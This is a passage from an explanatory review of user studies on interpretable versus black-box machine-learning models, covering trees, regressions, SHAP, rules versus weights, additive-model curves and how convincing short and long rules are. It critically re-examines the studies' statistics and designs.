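Interpretable models as a group had no significant advantage in this task (p = 0.296 in both fields). The published results cover 160 people in each field. The significance test counts only people who succeeded with one model and failed with the other. Its published values imply that in each field, 20 people were right only with the black box and 13 only with the interpretable model, a lead of about 4 percentage points for the black boxes.

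With these counts, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 3 points for interpretable models to a lead of about 11 points for black boxes, so the non-significant difference does not show that the two kinds of model are equal. The data make a large advantage for interpretable models unlikely in this task.

The averages also hide large differences within each class. The appendix compares each of the other displays with the decision tree:

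| Display | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Worse than the tree (p = 0.099) | Worse than the tree (p = 0.002) |
| Black box alone | Better than the tree (p = 0.102) | Worse than the tree (p < 0.001) |
| Black box with SHAP | Worse than the tree (p = 0.185) | Better than the tree (p = 0.092) |

In housing, people were much worse at anticipating the black-box forest alone than the tree, and best at anticipating the forest with SHAP. Averaging the two forest results makes black boxes look about as easy to anticipate as interpretable models, but an agency's staff would do much worse with the forest without SHAP than with the tree. In education the order was reversed, and people did best with the black box alone.

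People did worse with the linear formula than with the tree in both fields, though only the housing result was significant. This agrees with Friedler and colleagues' finding that people work through trees more accurately than regressions. Bell and colleagues suggest that a formula tells people how a model works in general, while the task concerned one case. Readers can use the formula to calculate the answer for a single case, but people who finished the survey in ten minutes probably didn't do much arithmetic.

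### Why people misread the tree

The interpretable models had no significant advantage in naming the most important feature either (p = 0.087 in education and 0.108 in housing), and the tree did worst. In education, the right answer was the student's first-year grade. In housing, most people with the other three displays chose house grade:

| Display | Chose first-year grade (education) | Chose house grade (housing) |
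|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Black box alone | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |

With the housing tree, 30 people chose living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground and 20 chose house grade. Bell and colleagues believe that many people picked either the feature at the root (the question at the top of the diagram) or one from the bottom of the tree, even though they had read an explanation of which features mattered most.

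A feature's importance in a tree usually depends on how much all the questions about it improve the predictions. The feature at the root is a tempting answer because every case passes through it, but it may not be the most important. Suppose the root question is about living area and prevents 60 mistakes, while two later questions about house grade prevent 50 and 40. House grade is then the more important feature, with a total of 90.

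A tree can still be very good for helping people follow individual cases. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a study that asked people which part of a medical model applied to patients with certain characteristics. With a tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% for the corresponding question about a list of rules. The reader of a tree only has to follow the branches. To rank its features, they would need to know how many cases each question in the tree affects and how much it helps, which they can't tell from a feature's position.

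For the housing results, the published p-value implies that the black boxes were ahead by 11 right answers. But the high scores suggest that house grade was the right answer for the forest and the regression. If it was, the black boxes were ahead by at least 19, whichever feature was right for the tree. The housing evidence against the interpretable models may therefore be somewhat stronger than the reported test suggests.

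### Confusion

Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the black boxes in both education (p = 0.004) and housing (p < 0.001). In housing, they also felt they understood the interpretable models less well (p = 0.014). Bell and colleagues summarize their study as finding no difference on any of their four measures, but these results from their appendix contradict that.

In education, 53% of people who saw the linear regression gave it an average confusion score of at least 4 out of 5, compared with 38% for the black box with SHAP, 27% for the tree and 20% for the black box alone. The researchers attribute the confusion to information overload, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also suspected. Their evidence is that confused participants in education were worse at anticipating the output, except when they saw the black box alone.

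However, people rated their confusion after doing the tasks. Someone who had struggled with a task would be more likely both to get it wrong and to report being confused, however much information was on the screen. Overload also doesn't explain the housing results, where people found the black box with SHAP less confusing than the tree (p < 0.001) and the black box alone about as confusing as the tree (p = 0.885). Adding a SHAP chart put more information on the screen in both fields but seems to have helped in only one.

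### How hidden the black box was

Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, just as they can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture. They may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of this claim because no model was fully hidden, and every participant had information about which features mattered most. In the sample screens for the black box alone, darker rows mark more important features, so a participant could find the most important feature by looking for the darkest row.

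That information may also have been enough to anticipate many outputs. A teacher who knows that the model relies on first-year grades can guess that it will predict failure for a student with very low ones. The teacher might make the same guess without thinking about the model, simply because the student seems likely to fail. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases to guard against this, but Bell and colleagues used only four random profiles. Each person anticipated only one output per model, so a single unusual student or house could have affected the results considerably.

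The researchers acknowledge that the question about the most important feature was ambiguous. Participants saw one student or house but had to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall, and some instead named the one that mattered most for that case. This mistake rarely led to a wrong answer for people with SHAP, because the top feature in the chart was almost always the top feature overall. With a tree, someone thinking about one student might reasonably choose the last question on that student's path. Some people who chose features from the bottom of the tree may therefore have read the diagram correctly but misunderstood the question.

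The results are compatible with the apartment experiments, where seeing the weights helped people predict a two-feature model. In those experiments, people with a hidden model had to guess a price in dollars without knowing how much each feature mattered. Friedler and colleagues' participants could not rely on common sense either, so people in both studies needed the calculation to answer accurately. Bell and colleagues' participants had a summary of the model and some knowledge of the subject, and only had to answer "yes" or "no". Their study therefore compares a full calculation with a summary, more than it compares an open model with a closed one. It suggests that a summary is often enough for a quick guess about an ordinary case.

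A better test would include a group with no information about feature importance. It would also give each person many cases, including some where the model's output goes against common sense. Knowledge of schools or houses would not help with those, so people would have to understand the model.

### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

If people understand a black box about as well as an interpretable model, an agency might as well choose whichever is more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data with meaningful features. The school and housing records are data of this kind, and Bell and colleagues trained several models on them:

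| Model | Used by participants | Education: accuracy | Education: precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

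Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. Precision here is the share of "yes" predictions that are right among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest. Precision matters more than accuracy to a tax office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.

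The best models of each kind differed by about 0.01 in accuracy. In housing, that difference reduces the error rate from about 12% to 11%, which eliminates roughly one mistake in twelve. In precision, the best models tied in education, but in housing XGBoost beat the best interpretable model by 0.07.

The 0.07 may overstate the difference. About a quarter of the houses sold for $645,000 or more, so if a model picks out a quarter of all houses, its precision (the share of its picks that are expensive) should nearly equal the share of expensive houses it finds. The two figures agree for most of the housing models, but XGBoost found only 77% of the expensive houses, despite its precision of 0.85. Linear and logistic regression found 74%. By this measure the gap is 0.03, which would mean XGBoost finds about 7 or 8 more of the 250 expensive houses in every 1,000.

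No participant used XGBoost. The forest they used had the same precision as the linear regression in education and the tree in housing. Bell and colleagues write that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand, but they did not test the model behind the 0.07 gap on people.

The education data were also flawed because two features, absences and past failures, included information from the year the models were supposed to predict. Bell and colleagues thought this did not harm the comparison because it helped both kinds of model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that view in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. When they removed two features that can be consequences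 of heart disease, an earlier diagnosis and a chest scan, every model's score fell by about 0.05. The gap between the best and worst models grew only from 0.003 to 0.0045.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. After the removal, the score was 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model, 0.8440 for the best black box, and 0.8405 for plain logistic regression. They had decided in advance that a difference of 0.005 would be too small to matter, and their tests ruled out that the explainable boosting machine was worse than any of its nine rivals by more than that. Bell and colleagues would have needed a test of this kind to support a claim that people understand the two types of model equally well.

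### Which datasets favour simple models

Simple models can lose more accuracy on other datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen to represent practical problems, and included linear models only as a simple baseline. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, still performed well. The best neural networks matched or beat them when several tuned versions of the same network were combined. Combinations of different kinds of model did best. Anyone who wants the highest accuracy is therefore likely to need a model that is much harder to read than a formula or a single tree.

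INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison of very small interpretable models with black boxes on nearly 100 datasets. In almost 70% of them, an interpretable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. This supports Rudin's view that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, but in about three in ten datasets the replacement did reduce accuracy.

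The kind of prediction also seems to matter. When Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models with one another, linear models were among the worst at predicting quantities, but most of the models performed similarly on yes-or-no questions. Bell and colleagues had turned house prices into a yes-or-no question, so the simple models might have fallen further behind if they had had to predict the price itself.

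Linear and additive models do worst when the effect of one feature depends on another. Demand for shared bicycles is an example. A commuter city might need many bicycles at 8 a.m. on a working day but few at 8 a.m. on a Sunday, and a model with a single curve for the hour must add the same amount on both days. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports these errors for predicting bicycle demand:

| Model | Typical error |
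|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| Explainable boosting machine, one feature per curve | 99.8 |
| Koike's model, with simplified pairs of features | 66.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine, with pairs of features | 49.4 |

Adding pairs of features halved the additive model's error. A designer who tried only the version without pairs might have concluded that interpretable models could not handle the problem.

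Black boxes have also improved since 2022. Some newer ones are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for the latest generation in a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. The margin can be small, though. The best black box in the heart attack comparison was also a tabular foundation model, and it beat the explainable boosting machine by only 0.001.

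Researchers have not usually tested people on the interpretable models that compete best with black boxes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the output of a formula with two weights fairly well, but an accurate additive model may have dozens of curves and charts for pairs of features. Koike argues that these charts are often so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against subject knowledge, even though researchers classify the model as a glass box. Koike's model uses 15 charts, each showing a single smooth hill or dip. With this simplification, its typical error on the bicycle data was about a third larger than that of the explainable boosting machine with feature pairs.

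## Rules, weights or curves: how the form of a model affects understanding

The same model can sometimes take more than one form. Zhong and colleagues point out that an additive model whose curves all consist of flat steps can be turned into a decision tree that makes the same predictions. Each level of the tree covers one feature, with a branch for each step in that feature's curve. Suppose there are three features with four steps each. The additive version is a list of twelve numbers, and a reader looks up three of them and adds them. The tree can have up to 64 leaves (4 × 4 × 4), but a reader can reach any of them by answering three questions. Both versions have the same features and accuracy, so neither factor could explain a difference in how well people understand them.

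### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of if-then rule. A decision table is a grid of conditions in which exactly one column applies to each case. The simpler kind of rule has one feature in each condition, while an oblique rule combines several, such as "income plus twice the savings is over $50,000". People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other forms, and found tables the easiest to use.

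The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Tables probably suit the last task because a reader can compare them column by column. But tables grow quickly. Six yes-or-no features can require 64 columns, so the advantage may not extend to larger models.

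Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used only trees and varied their shape. They recruited 69 researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. People did four kinds of task:

| Task | Average time | Correct |
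|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Say which features must change, or stay the same, to reach a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as not flying for birds | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

People slowed down most when they had to read further down the tree. When they classified animals, a deeper answer took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves and branches at each question also slowed people down, but mainly on questions that were already difficult. The effect of depth fits the finding from the hand-run trees that longer paths took more work.

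When people rated whole trees, however, their ratings correlated almost perfectly with the number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees) and much less with the depth of the tree (0.57). A tree therefore seems to look harder the larger it is, although the time needed for one answer depends on the length of the path. Piltaver and colleagues suggest putting the most common and most important cases near the top, so that most readers need to follow only a short path, even in a large tree.

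How a decision tree was presented affected people's preferences about as much as its size did. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by an average of 2.31 points, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points. The survey used the same style of diagram throughout, so familiarity may have increased the preference for it. Negated statements slowed people down more than extra depth, leaves or branches did.

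### How people reason with weights and rules

Comparisons of rules with weights have given conflicting results. Friedler and colleagues' participants worked out the outputs of decision trees more accurately than those of regressions, while Hase and Bansal reported that LIME's weights helped people predict a model's outputs better than rules did. *Rules or Weights?*, by Rawshan, Wang and Lim, examines how people reason with each form to find out why one might work better than the other.

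The researchers trained one small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features each. They then fitted two surrogate models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to imitate each network, so the weights and rules that people saw only approximated how the networks classified items. They labelled the two possible answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

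First, 24 undergraduates thought aloud while they predicted the network's answers and then changed one feature to alter those answers. Sometimes they could see the explanation and sometimes they had to remember it.

Students given weights predicted the answer in two ways. In approximate calculation, they multiplied the larger values by their weights, ignored the small contributions and estimated whether the total was above zero. In what the researchers call feature attribution, they skipped the arithmetic. They looked at bars marking each value as high or low, remembered which features favoured which answer, and judged which side was stronger. Students given rules started at the top of the tree and compared one value after another with its threshold.

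One student described tracing a wine with 13% alcohol and 0.77 grams of sulphates per litre. Suppose its vinegar taint (acetic acid) is 0.32 grams per litre. The student's path through the tree was:

- alcohol is above 11, so go right
- vinegar taint is below 0.56, so check the sulphates
- sulphates are above 0.5, so the answer is Type 2

Here is the same wine with invented weights, leaving out the other three features. A total above zero means Type 2.

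| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 13 | 1 | 13.00 |
| Sulphates (g/L) | 0.77 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Vinegar taint (g/L) | 0.32 | −4 | −1.28 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −10.50 |
| **Total** | | | **3.53** |

Someone using approximate calculation might think "13 plus 2 minus 10 is well above zero" and answer Type 2. Someone using feature attribution would see that alcohol is high and vinegar taint is low, both of which favour Type 2. Both shortcuts work here because the total is far from zero. When a total was close to zero, one student said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

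Changing the answer to Type 1 takes more thought. With the weights, the total has to fall by more than 3.53. Lowering the alcohol to 9.4% would be enough, but removing all the sulphates would reduce the total by only 2.31. Some students divided the required change in the total by a feature's weight. Others moved a feature with a large weight until they felt that the answer should change.

With the tree, the easiest change is at the end of the path, where lowering the sulphates to just under 0.5 gives Type 1. Some students preferred to cross the threshold at the top because they could use the same change every time, but this can fail. As the same student remembered the tree, a wine with between 9.8% and 11% alcohol and less than 0.33 grams of vinegar taint is also Type 2. Lowering this wine's alcohol from 13% to 10.5% would therefore move it to a different branch but leave it as Type 2.

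Students with either explanation sometimes repeated a change they had made to an earlier wine. The researchers call this the availability heuristic. It takes almost no effort, but a change that worked for one wine may not work for the next.

### Accuracy with weights and rules

For their main study, Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people through Prolific, not counting 300 others they excluded for failing questions about how the explanations worked. Participants saw weights, rules or a random mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, learning the right answer after each one, and then tried to change the network's answer for 40 more. The researchers reported 27,600 trials in all.

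Guessing would give 50% in forward simulation. The researchers chose cases so that the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, which means that someone who followed the explanation perfectly would score 90%. Rules and weights differed significantly in these comparisons:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation from memory, wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Forward simulation with the explanation on screen, mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
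| Counterfactual simulation, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Weights therefore worked better for wine and rules worked better for mushrooms, but not under all conditions. When the explanation was on screen, for example, people using rules scored 74.8% on wine, and the paper reports no significant advantage for weights. The researchers suggest that rules suited mushrooms because the mushroom features had less regular effects, which a weighted sum cannot represent well. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have contributed.

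Rules were much harder to recall than to read. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the weights did not significantly change accuracy. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalize. But participants also learned the network's answer after every forward trial, so they could have worked out which features mattered without much use of the weights. A group that received feedback but never saw an explanation would have helped separate these possibilities.

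Size had no significant effect. People had either three or six weights, or a tree with two or three levels of questions. With about 30 people for each combination of data, form and size, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a model with two visible weights much better than one with eight, but they had to give a dollar price. Here they only had to decide whether the total was above or below zero, and the students' shortcuts suggest that people can often do that by looking at a few features.

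People did worse at counterfactual than forward simulation, as in the alien experiments, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. People used the surrogate to plan each change, which counted as correct only if it altered the network's answer. In the researchers' simulations of people using the wine tree, changes that crossed a threshold altered the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. Participants with rules also made smaller changes than those with weights, probably because they stopped just past the threshold. Some of them may have understood the tree perfectly and still failed. This could not happen with a glass-box tree, so the 26.8% is weak evidence of how well people could use one.

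### Trading accuracy for time

Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a program that simulates a person using these explanations. The program estimates how likely each strategy is to give the right answer and how long it will take, then tends to choose the one with the highest value:

value = chance of being right − γ × time in seconds

Here γ (gamma) is the amount of accuracy that the simulated person will give up to save one second. In simulations of the wine task with the explanation on screen, using feature attribution gave the right answer 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, compared with 72.1% and 8.7 seconds for tracing the tree. Tracing loses 3.4 percentage points of accuracy but saves 2.5 seconds, so it has the higher value when γ is above about 1.4 points per second. For people who saw both kinds of explanation, the program's results favoured tracing, even on the wine task.

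The researchers gave the program a memory in which items are easier to recall if the simulated person has used them often or recently. This suggests why rules are hard to remember. To trace a tree from memory, a person has to recall each question, its threshold and where each branch leads, and one gap can stop them from reaching the end. If they had an 80% chance of recalling each of three steps, they would complete the path about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). But someone who forgets one of six weights can still make a reasonable guess from the other five.

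In forward simulation, the program's average accuracies across 12 conditions closely matched those of the participants (a correlation of 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points). The match was weaker in counterfactual simulation (a correlation of 0.72, with a typical error of 5.5 points). The researchers had adjusted three settings for each participant to fit the answers used in this comparison, so the figures show only that the program can reproduce people's behaviour, which is easier than predicting how new people will handle a new explanation.

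Rawshan and colleagues also compared CoXAM with simpler accounts of how people answer. CoXAM fitted the forward answers better in almost every condition, even after a penalty for its extra settings. The exception was the mushroom task with rules, where it was enough to assume that people followed the tree and sometimes made mistakes.

The program infers strategies from people's answers because only the 24 students described their reasoning. According to the simulations, people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the counterfactual trials, even though this was the least accurate strategy. If that is right, a short lesson on how to use the tree might help more than a different tree. The researchers suggest such training but did not test it.

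### Reading curves

An additive model has a curve for each feature instead of a weight, so a reader can't sum up a feature's effect in one number. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) measured how much effort different curves seemed to take to read. They removed the labels from 144 curves and had 57 people rank them, compare them in pairs and rate the mental effort of reading them on a scale from 1 to 9. They excluded another 26 people who didn't get a perfect score on a test of reading line graphs, so the results come from people who were already good at reading them.

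The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, predicted the ratings best:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because the formula uses a logarithm (ln), each extra kink adds less to the score than the one before. A second kink adds 0.56 points, and a twelfth adds 0.11. The paper gives three curves for the same feature, fitted by different methods. They have 4, 6 and 50 kinks and score 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. A sparsity penalty would count each curve as one feature.

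The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Counting the stretches between changes of direction, which is close to COGAM's approach, explains 85.7%. Individual judgements were less predictable. When people chose the harder of two curves, they picked the one with more kinks 75% of the time and the one with fewer 16% of the time. In the remaining cases, both curves had the same number of kinks.

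Kruschel and colleagues measured how hard the curves seemed rather than how well people understood them. A preliminary analysis found that more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort. But people saw one curve at a time, without knowing what it described, whereas someone reading a whole model has to combine several.

Combining curves is harder when the model also includes pairs of features. Designers usually show each pair as a heatmap, a grid in which colour represents the two features' combined contribution. In one model of bicycle rentals, a reader who wanted to know the effect of the hour had to combine a curve with seven heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes instead drawing several curves for the same feature, such as one for working days and one for days off, so that the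 reader needs only the curve that applies.

The researchers tested this on 25 people, about half of whom considered themselves advanced or expert in machine learning and data analysis. Participants answered 54% of questions correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The comparison seems to rest on only two questions in each format. On the question of how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, 40% (ten people) were right with the curves and 12% (three people) with the heatmaps. On the other question, 68% were right with the curves and 56% with the heatmaps.

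All participants used the separate curves first, after practising on a simpler example, and had no similar practice with heatmaps, so the size of the curves' advantage is uncertain. But experience with machine learning did not seem to help people read the heatmaps. The 13 more experienced participants scored 31% with heatmaps and 65% with the curves.

Separate curves can also mislead. In the bicycle model, temperature matters by day but hardly at night, so moving the hour from night to day also changes the contribution of temperature. The curve for the hour leaves out this second change, though dotted lines mark where it happens. The simpler display also loses some accuracy. On the bicycle data, the typical error was 62.4 with separate curves, compared with 54.8 for an explainable boosting machine with feature pairs and 100.2 for one without them.

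### Choosing among equally accurate models

Sometimes a designer can choose a more readable version without losing accuracy, because many different models can predict about equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a way to approximate the whole set of accurate additive models, so that experts can explore and alter the curves. It leaves open how a person could make sense of so many possible combinations of features.

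Rosenberger and colleagues had software choose among 92 versions of the bicycle model, which differed in which features they left out, how many pairs they included, how many steps their curves had, and whether some curves could only go in one direction. All explained at least 83% of the variation in demand. The researchers asked 108 people with management experience to imagine that they worked for a bicycle rental company and to rate how helpful various versions were. For 53 of them, the software used each rating to decide which version to show next, trying new settings at first and then increasingly using those the person had liked. The other 55 ended up with a version chosen at random.

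The 53 people ended up with 44 different versions, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that people need different models. That number alone is weak evidence, because handing out the 92 versions at random would have produced about 40 different ones. Individual people tended to rate the same setting consistently, which is better evidence of real preferences. But with only a few ratings per setting, some people would have seemed consistent by chance.

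Getting a preferred version did not measurably help. Each participant wrote five insights for managers, and the researchers scored them out of six for how specific they were, how well they fitted the business and how many factors they covered. The average score was 1.82 with a personalized version and 1.88 with a random one (p = 0.659). The groups also did not differ significantly in how useful or easy to use they found their models, or in how much effort they reported.

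The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Most insights described the charts, for example that rentals peaked at commuting times, which people could probably see in any version. Questions about wind or temperature might have produced larger differences. Some versions left out wind speed, so their readers could easily conclude that wind has no effect on demand. Others did not let the temperature curve change direction, so they could not show rentals rising in warm weather and then falling in extreme heat.

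## Whether shorter rules are more convincing

The experiments so far mostly tested how well people could use a model. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim asked which rules people find believable, and whether they find shorter rules more believable.

### Easy to apply, consistent with knowledge, convincing

Researchers often use "interpretability" for three different properties. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is close to what forward simulation measures. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

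A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is easy to understand, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. A model that predicts that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and fits people's experience, yet few would accept it as an explanation of the forecast.

Rules about cities show the same gap. People gave high ratings to a rule that predicts a high quality of life in cities that have hosted the summer Olympics, but low ratings to one that predicts it in cities where at least one record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations are based. Anyone could apply either rule, and neither contradicts common knowledge, but the second seems arbitrary.

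In that example, the shorter rule is more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that longer rules are often more convincing, partly because of rules for recognizing poisonous mushrooms. One method produced the rule "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", which covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. Another produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The researchers found the longer rules more convincing because they describe the mushroom more fully, though many people would probably find a foul smell convincing enough.

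### Comparing short and long rules

To test this, the researchers used learning software to produce 158 pairs of rules, one short and one long. Both usually covered about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate. Participants did not see the coverage or accuracy figures, and the researchers chose topics that people could understand without being able to judge which rules were true.

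Participants were recruited in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, and were paid seven cents per judgement. They read dictionary definitions of "plausible" and compared the rules on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. They were told that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct but could look up unclear conditions on Wikipedia.

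The researchers measured how length related to preference with Kendall's τ (tau), which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.20 means that in 60% of pairs of judgements, the one with the greater difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | People | Kendall's τ |
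|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 93 | 0.05 (p = 0.226) |
| Quality of life in a city | 36 | 184 | 41 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | 40 | −0.01 (p = 0.837) |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 84 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |

People preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and showed no clear preference for either length in the other two subjects. Across the researchers' five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgements, of which 2,056 compared two rules and the rest rated single conditions.

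The p-values are probably too small, because the researchers treated every judgement as independent although many people gave several. The mushroom result also depends on only ten pairs of rules. If the long rules in a few pairs happened to mention features that sound dangerous, people could have preferred them for their content instead of their length. The results are good evidence that people don't generally prefer short rules, but weaker evidence that length itself makes a rule convincing.

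### The conjunction fallacy

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 by describing an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

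That answer can't be right. Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The chance that she is both is

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) = 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

or 1.8%. Even if all 20 were feminists, the two chances would only be equal. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the extra detail can never make the claim more likely.

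Tversky and Kahneman explained this with what they called the representativeness heuristic, in which people replace a hard question about probability with an easier one about resemblance. People form a picture of Linda from the description and compare it with each option. She resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one, so the second option feels more likely. In the same way, five conditions together might create a picture that resembles a poisonous mushroom more than a single condition does.

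However, the extra detail about Linda adds to what has to be true, while an extra condition in a rule narrows the cases the rule covers and can make its prediction more reliable. For example, of the 2,000 films in the data, 995 are in English, and 518 of those (52.1%) have bad ratings. Only 55 are in English and came out in 2010, and 29 of those (52.7%) have bad ratings.

| | English | English and from 2010 |
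|---|---|---|
| Chance that a film meets the conditions and is bad | 518 / 2,000 = 25.9% | 29 / 2,000 = 1.5% |
| Chance that a film is bad if it meets the conditions | 518 / 995 = 52% | 29 / 55 = 53% |

Adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower how often the rule is right when it applies. Learning software adds conditions because they tend to raise this accuracy, so someone who prefers a longer rule without knowing how accurate either rule is may be making a sensible guess. They would be mistaken if they thought the longer rule applied to more cases, because adding a condition can never increase that number.

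### Misreading "and"

Some people may make that mistake because "and" has more than one meaning in ordinary English. In "He invited friends and colleagues", the friends need not be colleagues. Someone who reads a rule about "European capitals and World Heritage Sites" the same way will think it covers every capital and every site, and that each added condition widens it.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave new participants the same pairs of rules but added questions to the entry quiz. In each new question, one rule contained conditions that could not both be true, and participants had to prefer the other. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03, p = 0.624) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28, p < 0.001).

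The published p-values imply that the change for cities was about 2.6 standard errors, so it was probably not due to chance. But the harder quiz also excluded many more people, and those who passed may have been more careful in general. Misreading "and" probably causes part of the preference, but it can't explain all of it.

### Relevance, recognition and sample size

A longer rule is also more likely to include a persuasive condition. The researchers asked other people to rate how relevant individual conditions were, then checked whether these ratings predicted which rule participants had preferred. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (τ = 0.31). The same was true for mushrooms (τ = 0.27), but there a higher average relevance went with slightly lower plausibility (τ = −0.11). One convincing condition may be enough, even if the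 rule also contains several less relevant ones. However, the mushroom ratings came from only 31 people.

Familiarity might also make longer rules seem more plausible. According to the recognition heuristic, people who recognize only one of two things tend to assume that it ranks higher. For example, many people in the West guess that Hong Kong has more people than Chongqing, whose population is about four times as large. A longer rule is more likely to contain a name that the reader knows. The researchers used links between Wikipedia pages to estimate how well known each condition was and found no significant relationship with plausibility, though links may be a poor measure of what people recognize.

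When the researchers displayed the figures for the film rules, participants showed another bias, which psychologists call insensitivity to sample size. They preferred rules with a higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of films behind that share had no clear effect on their preference (τ = −0.08, p = 0.361). The 53% for English-language films from 2010 is based on 55 films and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for the 52% based on 995 films, so the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases and often fit them slightly better, so people who ignore sample size will tend to favour them.

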